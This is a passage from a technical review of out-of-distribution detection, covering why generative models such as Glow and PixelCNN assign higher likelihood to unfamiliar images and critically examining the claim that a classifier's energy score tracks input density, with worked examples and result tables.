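Here σ² is the variance of the Gaussian for z, and each α depends on the network's weights. The three numbers, measured from the images, are how much more the photographs vary than the house numbers in each colour channel, summed over all pixel positions. The expression cannot be negative, whatever the weights are, so house numbers should have the higher likelihood whichever of the two collections the model learned from. This agrees with the asymmetry.

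Nalisnick and colleagues wrote that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They confirmed one consequence directly by showing that moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, raised the likelihood of images from both datasets.

The approximation is crude, as they acknowledge. It describes the log density only near a single average image, and the clean result doesn't cover the ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies. But unfamiliar data also get higher likelihood in a case that needs no approximation. Suppose the training data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the unfamiliar data follow a Gaussian with the same mean and a variance of 0.8 in each dimension. Under the exact training density, the average log density of the unfamiliar data is higher by ½ × 3,072 × (1 − 0.8), or about 307 nats. The log density of the training data has a standard deviation of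 only 39 nats, so practically every unfamiliar point has a higher log density than every familiar one. If the roles are reversed, the average log density of the wider data is about 384 nats lower, and the detector works almost perfectly.

### Typicality

The Gaussian in that example is fitted correctly. Low density still fails to identify the unfamiliar points, because they lie closer to the centre than any of the training data.

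In high dimensions, a region can have high density and still contain almost no samples, because its volume is so small. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, where the log density is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample. But the volume of a thin shell of fixed thickness grows with the 3,071st power of its radius, so in practice no samples fall near the origin. Density and volume balance at a radius of about √3072 ≈ 55.4, and almost all samples lie between 53 and 58. Halving the radius from 55.4 raises the log density by about 1,152 nats but reduces the log volume by about 2,129, which makes the inner shell less probable by a factor of about e⁹⁷⁷.

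In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that something similar happens with images. They recalled that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, even though it gives house numbers higher likelihood. They therefore proposed to test whether inputs belong to the model's typical set, which consists of the points where −log p(x) is close to its average over the distribution. This average is the entropy H. For a batch of M images the test computes

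| (1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H |

and rejects the batch if the result is too large. Unlike Bishop's threshold, it objects to likelihoods that are too high as well as to those that are too low. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H as the average over the training images, and they set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out images. They found that the test rejected the following shares of unfamiliar batches:

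| Model and training data | Unfamiliar data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test wrongly rejected at most 5% of familiar batches in these cases. It does well on the two original pairs at M = 10, but using a batch gives it a large advantage because averaging evens out the differences between individual images. A classifier usually has to accept or reject one image at a time, and even with batches of two images the test misses most house numbers.

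The last row shows a different problem. PixelCNN's likelihoods for letters and clothing overlap almost perfectly, so no test based on likelihood alone can separate them. The same was true of Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, where the average likelihood of the CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of new faces.

The result of one comparison method also counts against the simplest version of the typicality explanation. This method ignores the volume term and checks whether the vectors z lie at the radius expected under a Gaussian. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and M = 25, it rejected only 35% of SVHN batches, while the likelihood-based test rejected all of them. This fits the 2018 finding that the Gaussian term is slightly lower for house numbers. In an ordinary Glow model, the vectors for house numbers lie a little further from the centre than those for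 photographs, rather than near the origin as the analogy suggests.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tested single images. They pointed out that the mathematical guarantees for typical sets cover only special families of distributions, and natural images may not belong to them. They proposed a test based on prediction errors. An autoregressive model predicts each colour value from earlier ones, and if the image comes from the training distribution, the rescaled errors should be uncorrelated, like white noise. The test adds up the squared correlations between errors a fixed number of rows apart and rejects images with a large total. It uses only the predicted averages, which are easier to learn than an entire density.

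They ran it with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and with a single Gaussian fitted directly to the pixels. These are the AUROC values after training on CIFAR-10:

| Score | PixelCNN++, CelebA | PixelCNN++, SVHN | Gaussian, CelebA | Gaussian, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Closeness to the median likelihood | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| White-noise test | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

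The two-sided likelihood test, a single-image version of typicality, corrects the failure on SVHN's house numbers but is worse than plain likelihood at detecting CelebA's faces, most of which have low likelihood. Wang and colleagues argue that the success of the white-noise test is evidence against a fault in the models, since a useful test can be built from the same models whose likelihood fails. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the white-noise test needs only good average predictions, which a model can make even when its density is very inaccurate.

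### Local pixel statistics

The most striking result in that table is the single Gaussian's 0.02. The model captures only the average brightness of each pixel and how pixels vary together, and it cannot represent a frog or a truck. It still fails in the same way as the deep models, but more severely.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) give an explanation that fits this in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They show that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general ways of turning images into Gaussian vectors that are not specific to the training data. A flow trained on photographs therefore learns mostly features that nearly all images share, and these apply equally well to images of house numbers.

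Smoother images can get a higher likelihood than the training images because their colour values are easier to predict from neighbouring values. Suppose a model predicts every colour value from its neighbours with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 10 brightness levels, which is correct for its training images. It needs 5.37 bits per value for those images. On smoother images, where the errors have a standard deviation of 5, it needs only 4.83 bits, even though its assumed standard deviation is too large for them. The difference is about 0.54 bits per value, or about 1,660 bits per image. This is the variance argument applied to differences between neighbours instead of to brightness.

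Kirichenko and colleagues also redesigned the coupling layers to bias the flow towards learning what the images depict, and OOD detection improved. So whether unfamiliar images get higher likelihood depends at least partly on the choice of model. They add that the properties that let flows generate realistic images can make them worse at OOD detection.

Wang and colleagues ran a test that removes most of the low-level differences between familiar and unfamiliar images. They kept CIFAR-10 as the training data and took the unfamiliar images only from CIFAR-100 classes that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10. Both collections come from the same larger set of web images, so they have similar textures. The likelihood of PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of 0.49 and that of the Gaussian 0.56, so likelihood hardly distinguished the two sets once their textures were similar. The white-noise test with PixelCNN++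 also fell to 0.58, which suggests that its earlier success came from texture too. The test did much better, at 0.84, when applied to what a VAE had failed to reconstruct.

These results don't prove that the models are wrong about the density. Encoding a photograph with Glow takes about 10,600 bits, while specifying which of ten equally common classes it belongs to takes 3.3 bits. An exact density would also depend on every detail of texture, and these details could dominate its value as they do the model's. The local-statistics explanation identifies what the model's likelihood responds to, but doesn't establish whether the true density would respond differently.

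### A prior of the wrong shape

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) attributed part of the problem to the prior, the simple distribution that a VAE or a flow assumes for z. A standard Gaussian has one peak, while the data may form several clusters. They replaced this prior with a mixture of Gaussians and reported lower likelihoods for the unfamiliar images in both main pairs.

A single Gaussian fitted to clustered data can assign a higher density to the gap between clusters than to their centres. For example, if one-dimensional training data form two equal clusters around −3 and 3, each with variance 1, the best-fitting single Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 10. Its density at 0 is 1.6 times its density at a cluster centre, although the true density at 0 is about 45 times lower. A mixture with two peaks correctly assigns 0 the lower density.

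Nalisnick and colleagues note that their variance analysis of constant-volume flows would still hold if the Gaussian were replaced with any other log-concave density, one whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere. The analysis does not cover a mixture with separate peaks, because the logarithm of its density curves upwards between them.

But the prior cannot be the whole cause. PixelCNN fails in the same way, and it has no hidden code, so it has no prior over codes. In the ordinary Glow, the Gaussian term is already slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, and the volume term reverses the order. A flexible enough network could also map a single Gaussian onto several clusters, and the shape of the prior would then matter little.

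### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) go furthest in objecting to typicality. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, they argue that the models estimate the density incorrectly. No one would expect to draw a house number from the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, even with infinitely many samples. If the true density at house numbers is zero, an exact model would assign every house number a lower likelihood than every photograph, giving an AUROC of 1, and the high likelihoods that trained models assign to house numbers would all be mistakes.

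Zhang and colleagues begin with a limit that applies to every method. A detector reduces an image to one number, and two very different distributions can produce the same distribution of numbers. For example, a second distribution could have the same spread of radii as the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions but always point in one direction. The Gaussian's log density depends only on the radius, so its values are distributed identically in both cases. Neither a low-density threshold nor a typicality test can detect the difference, even with batches of images. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any score computed from the true density fails to distinguish some other distributions from the true one. A detector can therefore only be judged against a stated range of OOD data.

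They then draw out what follows if house numbers do lie where photographs have positive density, as the typicality explanation requires:

- No method can separate the two collections without error.
- A wrong model can detect better than a perfect one. Imagine that only three images exist, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the training distribution and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the unfamiliar one. Ranking them by their true training probability gives an AUROC of 0.36. A model that wrongly puts the first image last gets 0.66.
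- The typical set is an arbitrary choice, since other sets also hold nearly all of the probability. In the Gaussian case, the region where the first coordinate exceeds −1.64 holds 95% of it.

Zhang and colleagues consider these consequences implausible enough to count against the typicality explanation. The first is a weak objection in high dimensions. In the earlier example with variances 1 and 0.8, the two distributions overlap everywhere, but their typical radii are 55.4 and 49.6, and a cut-off between them misclassifies only about one point in 100,000. The second is unwelcome to anyone who hopes that better density models will improve detection, but that is no reason to think it false. The case against the typicality explanation therefore rests mostly on the claim that the true density at images of house numbers is zero.

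A generative model can give unfamiliar images higher likelihood than familiar ones and still almost never generate them. A Glow model trained on SVHN has a negative log-likelihood of 2.057 bits per dimension on house numbers, while a model of CIFAR-10 has 3.464 on photographs. If the SVHN model is mixed into the CIFAR-10 model with a weight of one in a million, the likelihood of photographs barely changes. House numbers have an advantage of 1.407 bits on each of 3,072 values, and the small weight reduces the total by only about 20 bits. Their log-likelihood is therefore still about 4,300 bits higher than that of photographs. The mixed model would produce a house number about once in a million samples, so a researcher who looked at a few thousand would almost certainly see none.

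This calculation supports Zhang and colleagues, who report that models with good samples and a high average likelihood on test photographs can still fail at OOD detection. An error far too small to show up in either measure is enough to reverse the ranking. But the calculation also weakens their case, because the exact density would have the same property as the mixed model if one in a million pictures in the true distribution were a house number. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few to distinguish a frequency of one in a million from zero. Both sides can explain the observations, and they disagree about a frequency that nobody can measure from the data.

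Wang and colleagues tried to get around this by constructing data with a known density. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated its distribution as the true one, and drew 80,000 images from it. They then trained two models on these images, PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, which learns a density without its normalizing constant. To make unfamiliar images, they set half of the VAE's hidden code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre of the prior. These images had higher likelihood than ordinary samples under the VAE itself, so an accurate model should also assign them higher likelihood. Both trained models did, but the energy-based model separated the two groups much less clearly than the VAE. Under the usual standard, which expects unfamiliar images to have lower likelihood, it would have looked like the better detector because its density was less accurate. The images were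 artificial, and the experiment doesn't settle the case of SVHN, but it shows that a low likelihood for unfamiliar images is not by itself a sign of an accurate density.

### Why tables of data behave better

Most of this work concerns images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, studied tables, where each input is a row of measurements. For each of the 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection, they trained NICE, an early constant-volume flow, on half of the normal rows. They then used its plain likelihood to separate the remaining normal rows from the anomalies, and compared it with 13 other detectors.

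The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best competitor. Its AUROC was below 0.6 on five datasets and below 0.5 on only one, yeast, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 competitors also scored below 0.5 on yeast. Plain likelihood did better overall than the typicality test.

Kim and colleagues formally count a failure only if most competitors beat the flow and the smallest of their margins exceeds a set amount. They found no failures by this definition, but it favors the flow, since a single competitor with a tiny lead is enough to rule out a failure. The simple count of one in 47 is more informative. They chose the settings of every method to maximize its average AUROC over these same datasets. A user without labelled anomalies could not do this, but the competitors had the same benefit as the flow.

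They offer two reasons for the difference from images. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, against 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the columns are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. To test the effect of dimension, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained a flow on those:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, 1,024 components | AUROC, 30 components |
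|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

With fewer dimensions, the bad results improve and the good one gets worse, but all three failures persist at 30 components. Dimension therefore amplifies an existing difference but doesn't determine its direction. Similarly, the AUROC for the Gaussian example with a variance of 0.8 is nearly zero in 3,072 dimensions and still only about 0.27 in 30, because the average gap grows in proportion to the dimension while the random variation grows only with its square root.

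The low dimension of tabular data can thus explain why failures there are mild, but not why they are rare. For them to be rare, the anomalies must usually be at least as spread out as the normal rows. This is plausible for faulty machines or fraudulent payments, and is close to what Bishop assumed.

To measure correlation, Kim and colleagues estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary. Their preferred estimator gives 11 for CIFAR-10, or 0.4% of the number of colour values. For the four tabular datasets they list as examples, the intrinsic dimension is between 39% and 81% of the number of columns. They also report that it was below half the number of columns in 82% of the 28 datasets where the flow ranked third or lower. That figure means little without the corresponding share for the other 19 datasets. The comparison between tables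 and images also cannot separate the effect of correlation from that of the number of dimensions, since tables and images differ in both.

ADBench also contains ten datasets of images and texts that a trained network has converted into feature vectors. On nine of them, the flow beat all the other deep detectors. Kim and colleagues note that Kirichenko and colleagues had also found the problem less severe with such features than with pixels, and they attribute this to weaker correlation. But the intrinsic dimension of the CIFAR-10 features is 23 out of 512, or 4.5%, which is much closer to the ratio for the images than to the ratios for the four tables. So weak correlation is unlikely to be the main reason that density works better on features. The network that produced them may have removed much of the texture that dominates the likelihood of pixels.

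## 2019 to 2021: The energy score and its claimed link to input density

The generative models that assigned higher density to images of house numbers than to photographs were separate networks, built to estimate density. A short formula can also turn a classifier's logits into a density over whole images. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) gave this formula in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* and trained networks so that the density would fit the data. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) applied the same formula to classifiers trained only to classify. They called the resulting energy score "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs".

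### A density built from logits

An energy-based model assigns a number E(x), the energy, to every input and defines the density as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Inputs with low energy have high density. Almost any function can serve as E, as long as the normalizing constant Z, again an integral over all inputs, is finite.

Grathwohl and colleagues treat exp(f_k(x))/Z as the joint density of input x and class k. Summing over the classes gives the density of the input alone:

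p(x) = [exp(f_1(x)) + ... + exp(f_K(x))] / Z

The energy score −E(x) is therefore the log-sum-exp of the logits. It is usually close to the largest logit. For example, it is 9.02 for logits of 9, 5 and 1. Dividing the joint density by p(x) cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax, so the network classifies as before.

The formula uses information that the softmax discards. If we add 4 to every logit of one input, the class probabilities do not change, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax are both multiplied by e⁴. But log p(x) rises by 4. Grathwohl and colleagues describe this as an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits", and they use it to represent the density.

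### Training the density to fit

The log of the joint density splits into two parts, log p(x) + log P(k | x). The second part needs only the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability given to the correct class. The first part contains Z, which nobody can compute for a large network, but its gradient with respect to the network's weights θ can be estimated:

∂ log p(x) / ∂θ = ∂(−E(x)) / ∂θ − average of ∂(−E(x′)) / ∂θ over images x′ drawn from the model

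Each training step thus raises the energy score of real images and lowers the score of images that are likely under the model. If the model assigns high density to images that never occur in the data, training will eventually sample some of them and lower their scores.

To draw an image, Grathwohl and colleagues usually start from an earlier sample and occasionally from random noise. They then take 20 steps that increase the energy score, adding a little noise each time. This short procedure only approximates a true sample. Training regularly diverged, and they had to restart it with lower learning rates or stronger regularization. They also could not compute likelihoods to check how well the density fit the data.

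They named the result a Joint Energy-based Model (JEM). The version trained on CIFAR-10 classified 92.9% of test photographs correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard classifier, and could generate new images. Its AUROC values for OOD detection were:

| Score | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p(x) | Glow | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| log p(x) | JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
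| Largest softmax probability | JEM | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Largest softmax probability | Ordinary classifier | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

JEM's density no longer ranks house numbers above photographs. But the same network's largest softmax probability detects all three collections better than the density, even though the training was meant to fit the density. Grathwohl and colleagues also tried a score based on how steeply the log density changes around an image, reasoning that an atypical image may sit on a narrow peak. With JEM, this score gave 0.83, 0.82 and 0.79, again better than the density.

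### Two arguments for ordinary classifiers

Liu and colleagues skip the difficult part of the training by taking any classifier trained with cross-entropy, computing the energy score from its logits and rejecting inputs with a low score. They justify this differently in two versions of their paper.

The version of November 2020 derives the equation

log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z

for any pre-trained classifier. T is a temperature that divides the logits, and Liu and colleagues recommend leaving it at 1. Since log Z is the same for every input, the energy score would rank inputs exactly as their density does.

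The April 2021 version replaces this derivation with the argument that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of the training data, so in-distribution inputs should end up with lower energy than others. The abstract still contains the phrase about theoretical alignment, and the conclusion calls energy scores "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

### What the first argument leaves open

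The equation of November 2020 is true by definition. We could replace −E(x) with the image's average brightness and define a density as exp(brightness)/Z. Brightness would then equal the log of that density up to a constant, but the density would have nothing to do with CIFAR-10. The equation links the score to a model's density, which is the first of the four steps. It gives no reason to think the model fits the data.

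Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications*, observe that p(x) is "not being optimized at all" when a classifier is trained in the standard way. They point out that adding any function c(x) to all the logits of an input leaves the softmax unchanged.

Two images with logits (5, 1) and (9, 5) both have a probability of 0.982 for the first class and, if that class is correct, a loss of 0.018. Their energy scores are 5.02 and 9.02, so according to the formula the input density is about 55 times as high at the second image as at the first. We cannot check this from the training loss, because the loss would be the same if the scores were swapped.

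Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the energy score with a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number. Their largest softmax probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. The energy gap of 4.08 is about the size of the one in the example. Adding 4.08 to each of the house number's logits would close the gap without changing any class probability.

### When the normalizing constant is infinite

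The formula also assumes that Z is finite. Many networks are built from linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and its logits are linear functions of the input within each region.

Suppose inputs can be arbitrarily large. If we move away from the origin in a straight line, we eventually stay in one region, where every logit changes at a constant rate. If any logit rises, exp(−E(x)) grows exponentially along that line and all nearby ones, so Z is infinite. Z is also infinite if the largest logit levels off in some direction. So Z is finite only if the largest logit falls without limit in every direction. This holds for finite ReLU networks without operations that bound or rescale the inputs.

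A good classifier need not meet this condition. Take two equally common Gaussian classes on a line, with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. The logits −x and x give exactly the right class probabilities. But the supposed density is proportional to exp(x) + exp(−x), which is lowest midway between the classes and grows without limit on both sides. At x = 10 it is about 7,000 times as high as at the class mean x = 1, whereas the true density is lower by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

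Colour values are bounded, so Z is finite for images, but the tendency to grow can still matter when an input lies outside the usual range. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, tested this with images whose colour values they had not rescaled to between 0 and 1. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, another summary of how well a score separates two groups. The energy score of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 got 30.69%, and a normalizing flow got 100%. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a detector that ranks every unfamiliar input above every familiar one gets 30.69%.

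Elflein and colleagues also varied the weight of the cross-entropy classification loss in JEM-style training. With a higher weight, the unnormalized density increased exponentially with distance from the training data.

### Whether training lowers the energy of the data

The April 2021 argument by Liu and colleagues does not depend on the normalizing constant Z. They define the energy of an input x paired with class k as −f_k(x) and show that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss lowers the energy of the correct class and raises the energies of the others. The correct class usually dominates the log-sum-exp, so they conclude that training lowers the energy of the input overall.

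We can check this with a simplified calculation in which each training step changes the logits directly. For an image with class probabilities p_k and correct class y, a small step of size η raises the correct logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit by ηp_k. To first order, the energy score changes by

η (p_y − Σ_k p_k²)

The bracket is never negative if the correct class already has the highest probability, so the claim holds for images that the network classifies correctly, but it can fail for images it misclassifies. For example, if the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.54 = −0.34, and the energy score falls.

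Training therefore tends to lower the energy of the training images, since a trained network classifies most of them correctly. But this does not make the score a density. JEM's training also raises the energy of images sampled from the model, and cross-entropy has no such term. Cross-entropy is computed only on training images, and the resulting weight updates can lower the energy of a house number as well. The bracket also approaches zero as p_y approaches one, so an image that the network already assigns to the correct class with high probability has little further effect on the score, whether it comes from a dense or a sparse region.

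### The mean logit

The shift c(x) is free as far as the loss is concerned, but the network and the training procedure still have to produce some value for it. An identity shows what that value is likely to be. The softmax formula gives log P(k | x) = f_k(x) + E(x). Averaging over the K classes and rearranging leads to

−E(x) = mean logit − mean log class probability

The logits (5, 1) have a mean of 3 and a mean log probability of −2.02, and subtracting the second from the first gives 5.02. Adding the same constant to every logit changes only the mean logit, so for (9, 5) the mean rises to 7, the mean log probability stays at −2.02, and the result is 9.02.

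Since f_k(x) = w_k · z + b_k, the mean logit is w̄ · z + b̄, where w̄ is the average of the last layer's weight vectors and b̄ the average of its offsets. For a single training image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w_k is

(p_k − t_k) z, where t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others

The p_k and the t_k each sum to one over the classes, so the K gradients sum to zero. Gradient descent therefore changes the individual weight vectors but not their sum, so w̄ keeps its initial value.

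Most training procedures also use weight decay, which removes a small fraction of every weight at each step. This shrinks w̄, and the gradients never lengthen it again. For example, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and an average learning rate of 0.05, w̄ shrinks to about 14% of its initial length over 78,000 steps, or about 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. w̄ also starts out short, because the average of ten independent random vectors is typically about a third as long as each vector.

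This derivation assumes the plain cross-entropy loss and gradient descent, with or without momentum, using the same learning rate and weight decay for every class. It doesn't cover optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight separately. A small w̄ makes the mean logit nearly constant only if w̄ · z varies little compared with the other term in the identity.

When the mean logit is nearly constant, the energy score is approximately a constant minus the average logarithm of the softmax probabilities, which measures how far they are from being equal. The score can therefore separate inputs that have the same top probability. Suppose two images both have a top probability of 0.99 and a mean logit of zero. If the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over nine classes, the energy score is 6.1. If one of those classes has 0.0099 and the other eight share 0.0001 equally, the score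 is 9.5.

The example images of Liu and colleagues are compatible with this. If ten logits average zero and nine of them are equal, energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11 correspond to top probabilities of 0.99996 and 0.997, close to the reported 1.0 and 0.99. Differences in the small probabilities can therefore explain the gap of 4.08 without a common shift in the logits, which the softmax cancels.

Liu and colleagues' temperature experiment supports the same conclusion. At a high temperature, T log Σ_k exp(f_k/T) approaches the mean logit plus a constant. When they raised T from 1 to 1,000, FPR95 got worse, as expected if the mean logit carries little useful information.

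If the mean logit is constant, two inputs with the same class probabilities have the same energy score, even if one is far rarer than the other. This is a problem for the density claim. The score would also share the overconfidence that Liu and colleagues criticize in the softmax. If a network's softmax confidence approaches 1 as inputs move far from the training data, its energy score increases without limit.

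The density that the formula defines would also be almost flat. Log-sum-exp is never smaller than the mean logit plus log K, so with ten classes and a mean logit of zero, every image has an energy score of at least 2.30. A photograph with a score of 11.19 can therefore have a log density at most 8.9 nats above a uniform distribution over all images. Glow assigns new CIFAR-10 photographs a log density about 9,700 nats above uniform on average, and the true density must average at least as high, because no model can have a higher average log density than the true distribution. The energy score could in theory still rank images correctly, but as a density model of photographs it is hardly better than assuming that all images are equally likely. On unbounded inputs, the same lower bound makes Z infinite.

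### Results on CIFAR-10

The energy score can still be a good detector. Liu and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and compared three scores on six OOD collections. These included Textures, which consists of close-ups of surfaces, and Places365, LSUN and iSUN, which consist mostly of scenes.

| OOD data | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | FPR95, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
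|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 15.00% | 0.8850 | 0.8522 | 0.9733 |
| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 12.89% | 0.9189 | 0.9096 | 0.9762 |
| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 68.57% | 0.8820 | 0.8989 | 0.8461 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80% | 8.26% | 39.22% | 0.9565 | 0.9835 | 0.9415 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15% | 27.58% | 42.62% | 0.9137 | 0.9424 | 0.9323 |
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 44.18% | 0.8983 | 0.9262 | 0.9266 |
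| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 37.08% | 0.9090 | 0.9188 | 0.9327 |

At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the energy score accepts far fewer OOD images than the largest softmax probability does, but its average AUROC is only about 0.01 higher. On SVHN and Textures, its FPR95 is better but its AUROC is lower, so it separates the images worse at some stricter thresholds. The large improvement in FPR95 therefore depends partly on the choice of threshold.

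The gains also vary with the training data. The average FPR95 fell from 22.52% to 13.83% for a network trained on SVHN, and from 80.4% to 73.6% for one trained on CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-100 network, most of the drop came from the cropped LSUN images, and FPR95 on SVHN rose slightly, from 84.59% to 85.82%.

The Mahalanobis score is much better than the energy score on Textures and SVHN, but much worse on Places365 and cropped LSUN. If both scores ranked inputs by density, their FPR95 and AUROC would agree on every dataset, so at least one of them must depart substantially from that ranking. Some of the difference could come from the Mahalanobis detector's settings, which Liu and colleagues note need tuning.

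### The reviewers' question

NeurIPS published the paper in 2020 along with its reviews. One reviewer was puzzled that JEM's log p(x) had done much worse in the earlier paper than the energy score did in the new one. JEM's log p(x) is the energy score minus a constant, so the two should detect equally well. The reviewer also noted that the submission compared the energy score only with JEM's softmax and not with its density.

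After the authors replied, the reviewer wrote that the response had settled every concern except one about the fine-tuning loss, and raised the paper's score to 6. The published paper includes JEM's density in the comparison. These are the AUROC values for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, log p(x) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, largest softmax probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
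| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The formulas are the same, but JEM's training adjusts the level of the logits so that log-sum-exp fits the images, and an ordinary classifier's training does not. In the table, the classifier's energy score behaves like JEM's softmax rather than JEM's density, as the mean-logit identity would suggest. The comparison isn't controlled, because the networks also differ in design and training.

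Elflein and colleagues ran a more even comparison, in which they trained the classifiers and energy-based models themselves. On average, the classifier's energy score did much worse than the energy-based models. The difference was greatest on tables of measurements. On the Segment table, with one class held out as OOD data, the classifier's energy score got 33% on the precision–recall measure, compared with 98% for an energy-based model and 99% for a flow. On images the results were mixed. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the classifier's energy score got 63% and the flow got 58%. A fitted density can therefore do better or worse than the energy score, depending on the data, but the two are clearly different quantities.

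Another reviewer pointed out that density models were known to fail at OOD detection, and asked whether the energy score has the same problem, since it is supposed to be aligned with density. Liu and colleagues cite those failures as a reason not to rely on generative models, yet they recommend their score because it tracks density.

### Fine-tuning with outliers

Liu and colleagues obtained their best results by training the gap directly. They fine-tuned the classifier for ten more passes using additional images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection from the web, after removing everything that also occurs in CIFAR. To the cross-entropy loss they added a tenth of

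average of max(0, 23 − s(x))² over training images + average of max(0, s(x) − 5)² over outliers

where s(x) = −E(x) is the energy score. The penalty applies to training images that score below 23 and to outliers that score above 5. Liu and colleagues chose these limits for CIFAR-10 on validation data.

The average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 33.01% to 3.32%. Outlier Exposure, an older method that trains the network to give outliers equal class probabilities, reached 8.53% with the same images. On CIFAR-100, the average was 47.6% for the energy score and 58.1% for Outlier Exposure.

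The penalty has a definite optimum, but this is not the density. Suppose the network could give every image any score, and consider only the added penalty. Let p(x) be the density of the training images and q(x) that of the outliers. Where both are positive, the best score minimizes p(x)(23 − s)² + q(x)(s − 5)², which gives

s(x) = 5 + 18 · p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

An image whose probability density is three times as high among the training images as among the outliers should thus score 18.5, whether it is common or rare in both. The optimal score depends on the ratio of the two densities, which also replaces p(x) in Bishop's argument when novel inputs are not spread evenly. The success of fine-tuning therefore supports learning from outliers rather than thresholding the density of the training data.

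A third reviewer questioned the density argument for this part of the method too, because fine-tuning changes the function f, so energies from before and after fine-tuning are not comparable without normalization.

### Later papers and class-wise offsets

Later papers repeated the density claim. In *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) write that the energy score is provably aligned with the density of inputs, so that a higher score means a higher marginal density. This is correct for the density that the formula defines, but it does not follow for the density of real images. In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) state that the formula shows the energy score to be "directly related to the probability of the input sample". They then use the score to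 decide which unlabelled images to treat as familiar during training.

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, note that a classifier may give some classes systematically larger logits, even when the evidence for a particular image is no stronger. The energy score then reflects both the evidence in the image and the network's bias toward those classes. To correct for this, they average each class's logits over in-distribution images and subtract the averages before computing the log-sum-exp.

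This correction can reverse the ranking of two images. If the average logits of two classes are 2 and −2, an image with logits (6, −2) has an energy score of 6.0 and one with logits (−1, 5) has a score of 5.0. After centring, the logits are (4, 0) and (−3, 7), and the scores are 4.0 and 7.0. The derivation of November 2020 would apply equally well to either score, so it would imply that both rankings order the images by density, although they contradict each other.

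Gursoy and Mansard do not claim that centring makes the energy score a better detector by itself. They combine it with two other signals and describe it as an ingredient for that combination, not as a replacement for the original score. Their experiments also show that the original score's advantage over the softmax depends on the network. These are their AUROC values for classifiers trained on ImageNet, averaged over near and far OOD collections:

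| Network | Largest softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
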